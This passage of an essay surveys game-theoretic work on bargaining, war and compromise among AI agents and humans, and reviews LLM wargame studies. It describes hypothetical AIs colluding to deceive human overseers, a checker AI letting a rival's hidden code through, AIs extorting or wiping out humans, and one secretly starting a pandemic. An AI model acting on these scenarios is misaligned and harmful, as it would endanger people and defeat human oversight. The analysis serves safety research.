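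Kokotajlo adds that the race pushes agents to commit while they still know little. An agent that studies its rival first may discover a commitment by the rival that it then has to accept, so it can gain by committing before it looks. Yet both agents would be better off if they learned more about each other first. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code, and others could find its threats easier to believe. He isn't certain the problem is a big one.

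Superintelligent agents might see the danger and avoid it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally defended this view, arguing in part that an agent can resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

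### Rival standards of fairness

Agents can also clash while each is trying only to be fair. Suppose A and B have to divide ten racks of processors. A can use all ten, but B can use only six. Two well-known rules give different answers:

- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two agents' gains. That product is largest when each gets 5 racks.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The most A could gain is 10 racks and the most B could gain is 6, so A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.75.

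If A follows the second rule and B follows the first, they demand 6.25 and 5 racks, or 11.25 in total. In Kokotajlo's version, two AGIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

If A and B swapped rules, they would ask for a total of only 8.75 racks, leaving 1.25 unclaimed. So they clash only if each holds the rule that favors it. This may be common, because an agent choosing a rule has an incentive to choose that one.

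An agent can make such clashes rarer without letting others exploit it. In one version of an idea from Yudkowsky, whose work on this problem Clifton cites, an agent refuses unfair offers only some of the time. If A demands 6.25 racks and B thinks A should get 5, B can accept with a probability of slightly less than 0.8. A then expects slightly less than 5 racks from its demand, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 5, and the two still reach a deal most of the time.

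### A harmless substitute for war

Another remedy is to make the clash less destructive without changing what each side demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each delegate can send an army to claim the desert or keep the army at home for defence. If both send armies, the countries fight a devastating war.

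The parliaments could instead forbid their delegates to raise armies and let them send only an unarmed leader to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, nobody gets hurt. But the parliaments also tell the delegates to treat this outcome as being as bad as the war, and perhaps pay them the same for either.

| Who claims the desert | Payoffs to the countries with armies | Payoffs to the countries with leaders only | Payoffs the delegates go by |
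|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3 each | 1 each | −3 each |
| Only one | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other |
| Neither | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates face the same numbers as they would with armies, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other results stay the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* because it leaves neither side worse off, no matter how the delegates would have played.

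In the equilibrium where Alice and Bob behave alike, each claims the desert a quarter of the time, and war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't have to know any of this. If each expects its own delegate to win the desert, both will reject an agreement to take 1 each, but they can still accept the new instructions.

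AI agents are well suited to acting as delegates, and their owners could give them a *surrogate goal* that works in the same way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost it the same and be equally likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refused and the rival carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

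Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. The models were from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. Fine-tuning and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked much better than just telling a model to adopt the goal, which worked badly. In the three-prompt procedure, the model first checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Because the last prompt never mentions burning money, the model can't reason that the threat is harmless.

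The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. These experiments tested only the target of the threat, so they don't show whether a real rival would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to threatening to burn money.

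### When agents would agree to the substitute

Each country has to make its new instructions conditional on the other doing the same. If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade, gaining 5 while Aliceland lost 5. The delegates, Alice and Bob, must also treat the harmless clash as if it were a real war. If they acted on the countries' true payoffs, both would always claim the desert and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert.

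Agents that do have beliefs about how their rivals will bargain need a further reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies such agents. Each submits a program that keeps its original demand but adds a clause for renegotiation. If the demands clash and the other program has a similar clause, both programs move to an outcome better for both agents than fighting. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to include the clause, and none does worse than if it had given in completely. If both ask for 60%, this guarantees each at least 40%.

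But the safety net could make agents greedier. Suppose both know in advance that a clash will give each of them what it would have got by giving in. If B asks for 60%, A gets 40% from a clash no matter how much it asked for, so A loses nothing by asking for everything. The same is true of B. If both ask for everything, each would get nothing by giving in, so the safety net also gives them nothing.

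The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage their rivals to demand more. One possible test is whether B's demand would be the same if A refused to take part. A stricter test is whether it would be the same regardless of whether B expected A to take part. The group leaves open which test is right. If it is the stricter one, an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

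The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for improvements in randomly generated games of several sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common. It also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, because payments give the players something more to divide.

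Developers could accidentally rule out these methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could not adopt one. The group thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but it isn't confident enough to rely on that. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements.

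### Wanting the other side to have less

None of this helps if an agent would rather fight than see its rival do well. *Spite* means valuing another agent's loss. An agent that cares about its relative standing is spiteful in this sense, even if it feels no hatred. Suppose A and B each judge an outcome by their own holdings minus *k* times the other's. They dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

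1. A deal that gives A a share *x* is worth *x* − *k*(1 − *x*) to A.
2. War leaves A with *p* − 0.1 on average and B with 0.9 − *p*, so it is worth *p* − 0.1 − *k*(0.9 − *p*) to A.
3. A therefore prefers the deal if *x* is more than *p* − 0.1(1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*).
4. By the same reasoning, B prefers the deal if *x* is less than *p* + 0.1(1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*).
5. The bargaining range is 0.2(1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*) wide.

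The range shrinks for two reasons. The damage war does to B partly makes up for the damage to A, and each rack A gives away now counts against A twice, because A loses it and B gains it. If A has a 70% chance of winning, the results are as follows.

| Weight on the rival's holdings, *k* | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.12 |
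| 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

When *k* is 1, the agents care only about the gap between them, and a war that harms both equally leaves the expected gap unchanged. When *k* is above 1, for every possible division, at least one of them prefers war.

Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder spite makes the other causes of war more dangerous. For example, if the agents' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.1, they are too optimistic by a total of 0.1. Without spite, they can still make a deal, because 0.1 is less than the 0.2 they would lose by going to war. If *k* is 0.5, the same mistake makes a deal impossible.

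Clifton also describes *unforgiving* agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents that want different settlements behave just like agents that have locked in incompatible demands, except that neither chose to lock in its demand and neither would undo it if it could.

### Whether competition favours spite

Some kinds of training could produce spite. Clifton's main example is a developer who keeps whichever agents do best relative to their opponents. In a contest between two agents, an agent gets ahead by giving up 1 point to make its opponent lose 2, so an agent trained this way may learn to value its opponent's loss. Evolutionary theorists have studied how similar pressures could favour spite in animals. AIs could also become quarrelsome by imitating human biases that people would reject on reflection.

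Spite can also help an agent in bargaining. If A and B are evenly matched and neither is spiteful, B can settle by offering A as little as 0.4 of the prize. If A is spiteful, with a *k* of 0.5, and B knows it, B has to offer about 0.47. The advantage disappears if B is unsure how spiteful A is and offers too little, or if many agents become spiteful and only a narrow range of deals is acceptable to both sides when they meet.

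Spite is less useful when there are more agents, because most of the benefit of harming one rival goes to the others. Suppose every agent has 10 units, and A spends 1 unit to destroy 3 of B's. If A and B are the only agents, A's share of all resources rises from 50% to 56%. If there is a third agent, A's share rises from 33% to about 35%, while the third agent's rises to about 38% without it spending anything. With more than four agents, A's share falls.

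Concern for relative standing also obstructs bargaining less when an agent has many rivals. An agent that compares itself with the average of 100 rivals gives each one a weight of only 0.01, so its bargaining range with any of them is almost as wide as it would be without that concern. There is therefore little reason to expect strong spite in a competitive world of many roughly equal agents. The danger is greater where two or three agents hold most of the resources, or where developers train agents in two-player contests and then release them into a larger world.

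### Agents that value theft in itself

Barnett accepts that his argument doesn't cover every agent. In the exchange with Byrnes about law, he described an AI that values stealing or breaking property rules for its own sake, and agreed that giving it legal rights wouldn't make it behave. He thinks such agents are a small subset of possible agents, and that most others would have reason to work within a well-designed legal system.

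He concedes too much in one respect, because an agent that likes taking things by force may still prefer a bargain. Suppose A gets an extra benefit *t* from taking the data centre by force. This raises A's war payoff by *t*, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.2 − *t*. If *t* is 0.05, a range of 0.15 remains, and B can avoid a war by offering slightly more. Bargaining becomes impossible only if *t* is greater than the value of everything the war would destroy.

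In another way, his claim is too comforting. What matters is how common such preferences are among the agents that people build and that survive competition. Developers don't pick at random from all possible agents, and there is no agreed way to count those. A love of theft for its own sake may well be rare among the agents that get built and survive, since it is hard to see what would produce it. But agents that care strongly about relative standing, or that never forgive, can refuse a deal for the same basic reason, and training might produce them more easily.

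Byrnes objected that an agent with ordinary goals may also have no use for bargaining. He imagined an AI that would profit from secretly starting a pandemic, because its human partners are managing their part of a contract badly. It can't offer to hold off in return for payment, since the offer would expose the plan. If people did pay, the same AI or another could make a larger demand five minutes later.

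Barnett answered that in the near future a pandemic would damage the economy and provoke retaliation, and that humans would later matter too little to be worth attacking. The second part of this answer covers only attacks meant to remove an obstacle, but the AI in Byrnes's example attacks for profit. If success would double its wealth and getting caught would cost it everything, the attack pays on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%, and Byrnes put that chance at 40%.

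## Who is included in the compromise

An agreement can satisfy everyone who signs it and still ruin somebody else. In the winter of 1884–85, the European powers met in Berlin, without any African rulers, and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules were partly meant to stop the powers from fighting one another over it.

Most of the models so far have had only two parties, so nobody could be left out of the compromise. With more agents, the strong can avoid fighting each other by dividing up what belongs to the weak.

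### Two against one

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and all want a data centre worth 1. Any two of them can take everything from the third at no cost. If they split it evenly, A and B can each raise their share to half by taking C's third. C could then offer B 0.6 to change sides, leaving C with 0.4 and A with nothing. A could then win C over by offering it 0.5, and so on.

No division among the three agents is safe, because at least one of them always holds something that the other two can take and share. Economists say that such a game has an *empty core*, meaning that whatever the division, some group could do better by itself.

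Now suppose C can destroy a fraction *d* of the data centre before it loses. A and B have 1 − *d* to share if they attack, and 1 − *z* if they leave C with a share *z*. They gain from attacking only when *z* is greater than *d*, so C can keep a share of up to *d*.

A division is then safe from war if no agent's share is larger than the damage it can do. If each agent can destroy 0.4, an even split is safe. If A and B can each destroy 0.5 but C can destroy only 0.1, then giving A and B 0.45 each and C 0.1 is also safe.

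C might also be useful as an ally. Suppose A and B each have 45% of all military strength, C has 10%, and any side with more than half wins. C is then as good an ally as A or B, because any two of the three can win. But if three AIs have 30% each and humans have the same 10% that C had, no AI needs the humans as allies, because any two AIs can win without them and no AI can win with only their help.

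A strong agent may have a reason to protect a weak one, because without it the strong agent would have no possible ally if a third agent attacked. This reason doesn't apply if the weak agent is too weak to affect the outcome.

### Extortion as a settlement

If Byrnes's pandemic-starting AI could make its threat openly, people could pay it to hold off, and both sides would prefer that deal to the pandemic. Byrnes objects that this would be extortion, which can be repeated.

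Suppose each attack would cost people a fifth of what they own, so they are willing to pay up to that much to prevent it. No single payment leaves them worse off than the attack would, but after ten payments, each a fifth of what remains, they have only 11% of their property left. The ten demands could come from one AI or from ten different AIs, so a binding promise from the first AI never to ask again wouldn't be enough.

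People can discourage some threats by refusing to pay. If carrying out a threat would cost an AI money and gain it nothing, and it expects people to refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. But Byrnes's AI would gain from the pandemic itself, so refusing to pay wouldn't deter it. People would have to make the attack unprofitable, perhaps by getting better at catching whoever was responsible.

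All of this is consistent with the bargaining model, which compares each deal with the fight it prevents. A payment can therefore count as a gain even for people who were better off before anyone threatened them.

### A bargain among the AIs

Byrnes also argues that AIs that don't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property. He expects very competent, selfish AIs to be able to organise this.

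Fearon's model implies that a deal including the humans would be better still, because it would avoid a war. But in that deal, the humans would make concessions to the AIs in return for not being attacked. Byrnes expects war to become less damaging and less risky for the AIs over time, and living humans to have less to offer them. Eventually, the AIs might offer humans a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still be a Pareto improvement on war.

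Suppose that in a war the AIs would lose 10% of everything there is today, and that this percentage halves every year. In ten years, they would give up no more than about 0.01% to avoid a war.

Barnett replies that the economy is positive-sum. He accepts that AIs might extort things from humans, but he doesn't think this would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold during those ten years, a 0.01% share would equal the whole economy today, but if it grew only a hundredfold, the same share would equal 1% of today's economy. So his reply depends on growth keeping up with the fall in the cost of war. Barnett thinks humans could still secure something like a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledges he hasn't fully defended this view.

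Barnett also argues that a small group with little influence is hardly worth attacking. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's goals today, though they might if they controlled the world's major governments. He raises the objection that people kill wild animals just by clearing forests, even when the animals are no threat. He answers that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might keep up with AIs by enhancing themselves. But hunter-gatherers can negotiate too, and many have lost their land anyway.

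Whether humans are included also depends on how much AIs would gain by getting rid of them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn the biosphere for energy, or use so much of the sun's light that the Earth froze. Humans, having built one superintelligence, might also build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to remove them than to guard against this. He also expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

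Christiano replied that killing humans would give an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion by about a month. The AI would give up so little that even a very slight wish to keep humans alive would be enough to save them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well.

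Soares answered that his post was only about AIs that don't care at all. The self-interested agents in the argument for peace don't care either, so they would gain by taking even a billionth of the resources if doing so used up less than that.

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between AIs. Growing a few days faster would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share than its rivals, so an AI might wreck the human habitat to get ahead. Humans therefore have reason to want peace among AIs, even though that peace would make it easier for AIs to act together against them. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks it is easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

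### Whether AIs would protect the obsolete

Barnett also replies that AIs will want to protect less capable agents because they will be obsolete themselves one day. He compares this to the norms that protect old people, which he thinks exist partly because everyone expects to grow old.

Suppose one generation of AIs retires with savings of 100, and the next will retire with 150. If the younger generation seizes the older one's savings, and this becomes normal, it gains 100 now and loses 150 later. If it values later savings at nine tenths of their amount, the loss is equivalent to 135 today, so it does better to leave the older generation's savings alone. If the economy weren't growing, the younger generation would also retire with 100. Seizing the savings would then gain it 100 and lose it the equivalent of 90, so it would do better to seize them. Barnett's argument therefore works best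 when the economy is growing quickly.

The younger AIs could also take only what humans own and leave obsolete AIs alone. Suppose humans own 10. The AIs would gain 10 but risk losing 135 if their successors didn't make the same distinction. They should leave humans alone if they think the chance of this is more than about 7%. If humans own less, a smaller chance is enough to protect them.

But this treats a whole generation as one agent. If the generation has a thousand equal members, each will retire with 0.15, which is worth 0.135 today. A member that could take all 10 from the humans by itself would gain far more than it could lose, even if its theft was sure to end the norm, so somebody would have to stop it.

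Byrnes replies to Barnett, as he argues about law in general, that a rule among selfish agents has to hold against its own enforcers and against any coalition that would gain by changing it. A coalition of AIs might well prefer a rule that protects obsolete AIs but not humans.

### When many agents become a few

Members of a generation would have less reason to undermine each other if they were all copies of one AI with the same goals. Byrnes expects AIs to have much better economies of scale than human organisations for this reason. A company grows by slowly hiring people who may have their own aims, and it loses efficiency to bureaucracy as it grows. Copies of an AI could share a goal and communicate very quickly, and the AI could make more of them whenever it got more hardware. Byrnes therefore expects a small number of AIs, possibly just one, to end up with massive resources and power.

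Even a modest advantage from size compounds. If a bloc of copies holds 40% of all resources and grows by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 10%, it will hold more than half after five years and about nine tenths after thirty. By then it could probably dictate to everyone else, and the world would no longer be competitive in the way the argument for peace requires.

Having only a few blocs would also make it easier for AIs to plot against humans. If twenty independent AIs have to keep a plot secret and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the secret is safe only 36% of the time. With three blocs that each act as a single AI with the same 5% chance, it is safe 86% of the time.

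Copies of the same AI won't necessarily form a bloc, because they may work for different owners, or each may care only about its own running instance. This makes it hard for people to know whom they are bargaining with. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal would be with a single chat instance or with every copy of Claude at once. If one instance promised to report any plots, people would need to know whether the other copies felt bound by that promise.

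Byrnes thinks copying might eventually become less of a danger. If every chip on Earth ran an AI that could defend it against hackers and robots, there would be no spare hardware for a would-be conqueror to spread to. But he thinks getting there would be risky, and he sees nothing like this growth among companies or governments.

### Deals that humans can't join

Yudkowsky argues that humans would be left out even if there were many AIs with different goals. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he imagines twenty superintelligences sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. The programs in the weekly trading game could be honest with each other because each could read the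 other's code, and he doesn't think humans could take part in anything like that.

He concludes that setting AIs against each other will stop working once they are clever enough. His example is a paperclip maximiser that humans have told to check the designs of another AI, which secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let its designs through. If the checker could verify this commitment, both would do better by deceiving the humans. Or the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence in its design, written so that the checker could see that the superintelligence would divide the universe between them.

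*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* makes a similar point with a story about the leader of a developing country who tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations are rivals, but they communicate better with each other than with the leader. They see through the scheme and conspire to exploit the country.

Reasoning well about cooperation helps an agent get what it wants from those who have something to offer, but gives it no reason to share with those who don't. Some people still hope that advanced AIs would leave humans a share, because they expect agents that reason well about cooperation to be generous. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares calls it a common confusion to think that such agents are friendly to each other, and gives the example of a suggestion that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity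 a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs being able to verify each other's commitments, which hidden copies or unreadable networks could make difficult. Humans may also be able to verify more than he suggests. They can't follow a superintelligence's code, but they might be able to read a short program that holds a payment, or check that an AI has given up control of a power station.

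Humans could also offer rewards to any AI that exposes a plot, and they can promise payment through existing courts and contracts. AIs plotting to overthrow those courts can't use them to guarantee their promises to each other, so each would have reason to fear that the others would turn on it after they had won.

But the plotters wouldn't have to trust one another if they made sure each kept enough power to defend its share. Humans would also have to be willing to reward informants enough, and be able to tell true accusations from false ones. A very capable AI might plan a takeover too complicated for anyone to explain to a human judge, while an AI caught copying its weights onto a stolen server would be much easier to convict.

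*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives a more hopeful view of coexistence, using examples from biology. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Wolves and monkeys are fairly close in power, but bees and humans also benefit each other despite an enormous gap.

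In both examples, the species are useful to each other, so we can't infer from them what happens when one side has nothing left to offer. Peaceful coexistence can also be quite one-sided, as with beekeepers, who take the bees' honey and decide where the hives go.

### What terms humans could get

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and decides whether to trade with people or rob them. At first, people are strong enough to punish it. This deters theft only if people would be better off punishing theft than tolerating it, because otherwise the superintelligence knows they will do nothing.

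Thompson then assumes that people can't punish the superintelligence, and next that they can't escape to a rival either. A superintelligence that controls people completely may still leave them something, because it can take more in future if they keep producing. For example, suppose people would make 100 units if they could keep everything, and 1 unit less for each percentage point the superintelligence takes. It does best by taking half, which leads people to make 50 units and keep 25. If it seized all 50 in one year and people stopped producing, it would get nothing afterwards. It therefore sticks to half as long as it values next year's takings at least half as much as this year's.

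If people could flee to rival rulers, competition would push the rate below half, unless the rivals agreed to charge the same rate, as a cartel does. The rivals would then be at peace with each other, but people would be no better off than under a single ruler.

People in Thompson's model can also threaten to produce only what they need to live on, since nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. A superintelligence that wants those goods then has to pay for them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and it cares little about the future.

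Like Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights, this compromise protects people only while they make something that a superintelligence wants and can't get another way using fewer resources.

Asking whether AIs would "compromise" can conflate three questions: whether there is a war, whether anyone wastes resources, and whether humans get terms they can accept. Suppose humans own 20 units and AIs own 80, and the total would rise to 150 if all of it went to its most productive use.

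| What happens | War | Total afterwards | What humans have |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs attack and win | Yes | 130 | 0 |
| Humans surrender everything | No | 150 | 0 |
| Everyone keeps their own and nobody trades | No | 100 | 20 |
| They trade, and AIs get nearly all the gains | No | 150 | 21 |
| They trade and share the gains equally | No | 150 | 45 |

Four of these outcomes are peaceful. Three of those waste nothing, but in one of the three humans lose everything. The argument for peace gives us reason to expect agents to avoid the first row, but even if it is correct, we can't use it to predict which of the other outcomes will happen.

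Even the 21 units that humans get by trading might be too few to live on, because people need a lot of physical space. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would take up about 4% of the world's land. Farming currently uses about a third of the world's land. If humans kept only 0.01% of the land, they would have an area about the size of East Timor.

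A tiny share of a future economy that extends into space could still be plenty for people. But an AI that wanted to expand quickly would value land and energy on Earth most at the beginning, when people would also have nowhere else to live. Christiano's estimate of a month's delay suggests that leaving people enough would set the AI back very little. If that is right, people could survive on a share that is negligible to the AIs, provided that the AIs had some reason to leave it to them.

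People also disagree about what would be acceptable. Barnett thinks a comfortable retirement would be enough to make creating AI agents worthwhile. Soares mostly cares about whether humanity gets to make the future of the universe wonderful, so he would count a small reserve as a great loss. One commenter on his post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

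## What wars between humans and experiments with AI agents show

States are the closest thing we have to agents in a competitive world, since no government stands above them and each mostly looks after itself. The Correlates of War project, the standard record of how often states fight, defines an inter-state war as fighting between the armed forces of recognised states that kills at least 1,000 combatants in battle within twelve months. It lists 95 such wars between 1816 and 2007, about one every two years. By 2007 there were about 190 states, or nearly 18,000 pairs, so almost no pair started a war in any one year. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) counted every pair of states once for each year from 1816 to 1965 and found a new war in fewer than one in 2,000 of these cases.

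Most of those pairs could hardly have fought even if they had wanted to. Bolivia and Nepal, for example, have no way to reach each other and nothing to fight about. Bremer found that sharing a border raised the risk of war more than anything else he tested. Two AI agents on the same network may be neighbours in this sense, however far apart their hardware is.

A fairer measure is how often a serious dispute ends in war. The same project lists more than 2,000 militarised disputes since 1816, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Roughly one in twenty became a war. At that rate, ten disputes have a 40% chance of producing at least one war. The list leaves out disputes that states settled before anyone threatened force, so the true rate of settlement is higher.

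Bremer also found that pairs of states fought less often when one was far stronger than when they were evenly matched. This should somewhat reassure anyone worried that very unequal parties have only a narrow range of deals to choose from. But the weaker state may have given way, in which case the peace could have been harsh.

How common war appears also depends on which conflicts are counted. Besides the 95 wars between states, the project lists more than 300 civil wars and more than 160 wars, many of them colonial, between a state and a group outside its borders that was not a recognised state. The European powers that met in Berlin largely avoided fighting each other in Africa until 1914, but they fought many wars against Africans. Counting only inter-state wars would make those decades in Africa look peaceful.

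Rare wars can also be enormous. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in the inter-state list. It is also unclear whether war between states has become less likely. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before we could statistically rule out chance as the explanation.

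### Whether trade keeps the peace

In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of states from 1950 to 1985 and found fewer militarised disputes when both economies depended more on trade with each other. But Katherine Barbieri had found that from 1870 to 1938, pairs with very close trading ties were more likely to have disputes.

It is hard to tell whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade, because firms avoid trading with countries that they expect their own country to fight. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny accounted for this in 2004, they no longer found that trade made peace more likely. In 2010, Håvard Hegre, John Oneal and Bruce Russett took better account of the size of states and the distance between them, and found the effect again.

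*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other. They were more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world, because a country with many suppliers loses less by fighting one of them.

If the same is true of AI agents, trade will protect a seller only as long as the seller is hard to replace. An agent that can buy the same reports from a thousand other sellers loses little by ruining one seller.

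### Empathy or incentives

We can't infer from these statistics what would happen among agents that care only about themselves, because the people who governed all of these states had some concern for others. Wei Dai attributes the present peace partly to this concern. Barnett instead points to wealth, trade, older populations and women's votes, since women may be less likely to support hawkish politicians. If values did change, he suspects that economic growth and globalisation changed them.

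Barnett adds that if culture can change human nature so much, people may be more like AIs than we tend to think, since training data easily changes AIs too. Wei Dai finds this frightening. He also argues from history that societies often kill or dispossess people who consume much more than they produce, as communist governments did to landlords. He expects humans to be in that position once AIs do most of the work. Pensioners are a counterexample, but they can vote and have children who love them.

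A laboratory experiment gives Wei Dai's side some support. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a game in groups of four, where each student chose how much money to put into a common project. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. After each round, a student could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from someone who had contributed too little. A selfish player would never pay, because the benefit goes to strangers. But 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, and contributions were much higher than when punishment was impossible.

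So people do some enforcement for free, as Byrnes says they do for the law. Selfish agents might still cooperate by paying someone to punish cheats, but they would have to pay for enforcement that people do unprompted.

Historians and political scientists can usually fit the same war to several explanations, so studying wars more closely won't settle the question. Some blame the 2003 invasion of Iraq on uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, and others on fear of what Iraq might build later. This is part of what Wei Dai meant when he said economists are still confused about war. In experiments with AI agents, by contrast, researchers can change one condition at a time and run the same dispute again.

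### Attack or settlement in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran one of the first large tests in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They simulated eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, with the same language model playing all eight. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and send messages. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and ran each model ten times in each of three starting scenarios.

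Every model escalated at the start, and none moved significantly back towards peace over the 14 turns. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All the models built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed and the rules gave some benefits for doing so. For most of these models, the result looks more like an arms race than a general war.

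These models are long out of date, but newer ones can behave worse when the rules reward it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose an action. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

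Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss. War damaged both sides' forces, but that mattered mainly because it affected who won.

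The argument for peace doesn't apply to such a game. If only winning counts, fighting doesn't reduce what the two sides get in total, so no deal can leave both better off than fighting would. A concession in Payne's game only brought defeat closer. His results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a contest that rewards escalation, but not that they would refuse a deal that left both sides better off.

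In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. In the games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Theory predicts this change, since a selfish trader also has less reason to be honest once it knows which week will be the last. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

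The games in which a model played itself are a small test of whether identical agents get along. When Claude played Claude, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Sharing weights was evidently not enough to make two players act as one party, at least after Payne had assigned them rival countries.

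Models escalate less when asked for advice than when playing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on thousands of multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each model every question five times. On the questions about a crisis, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended strikes most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

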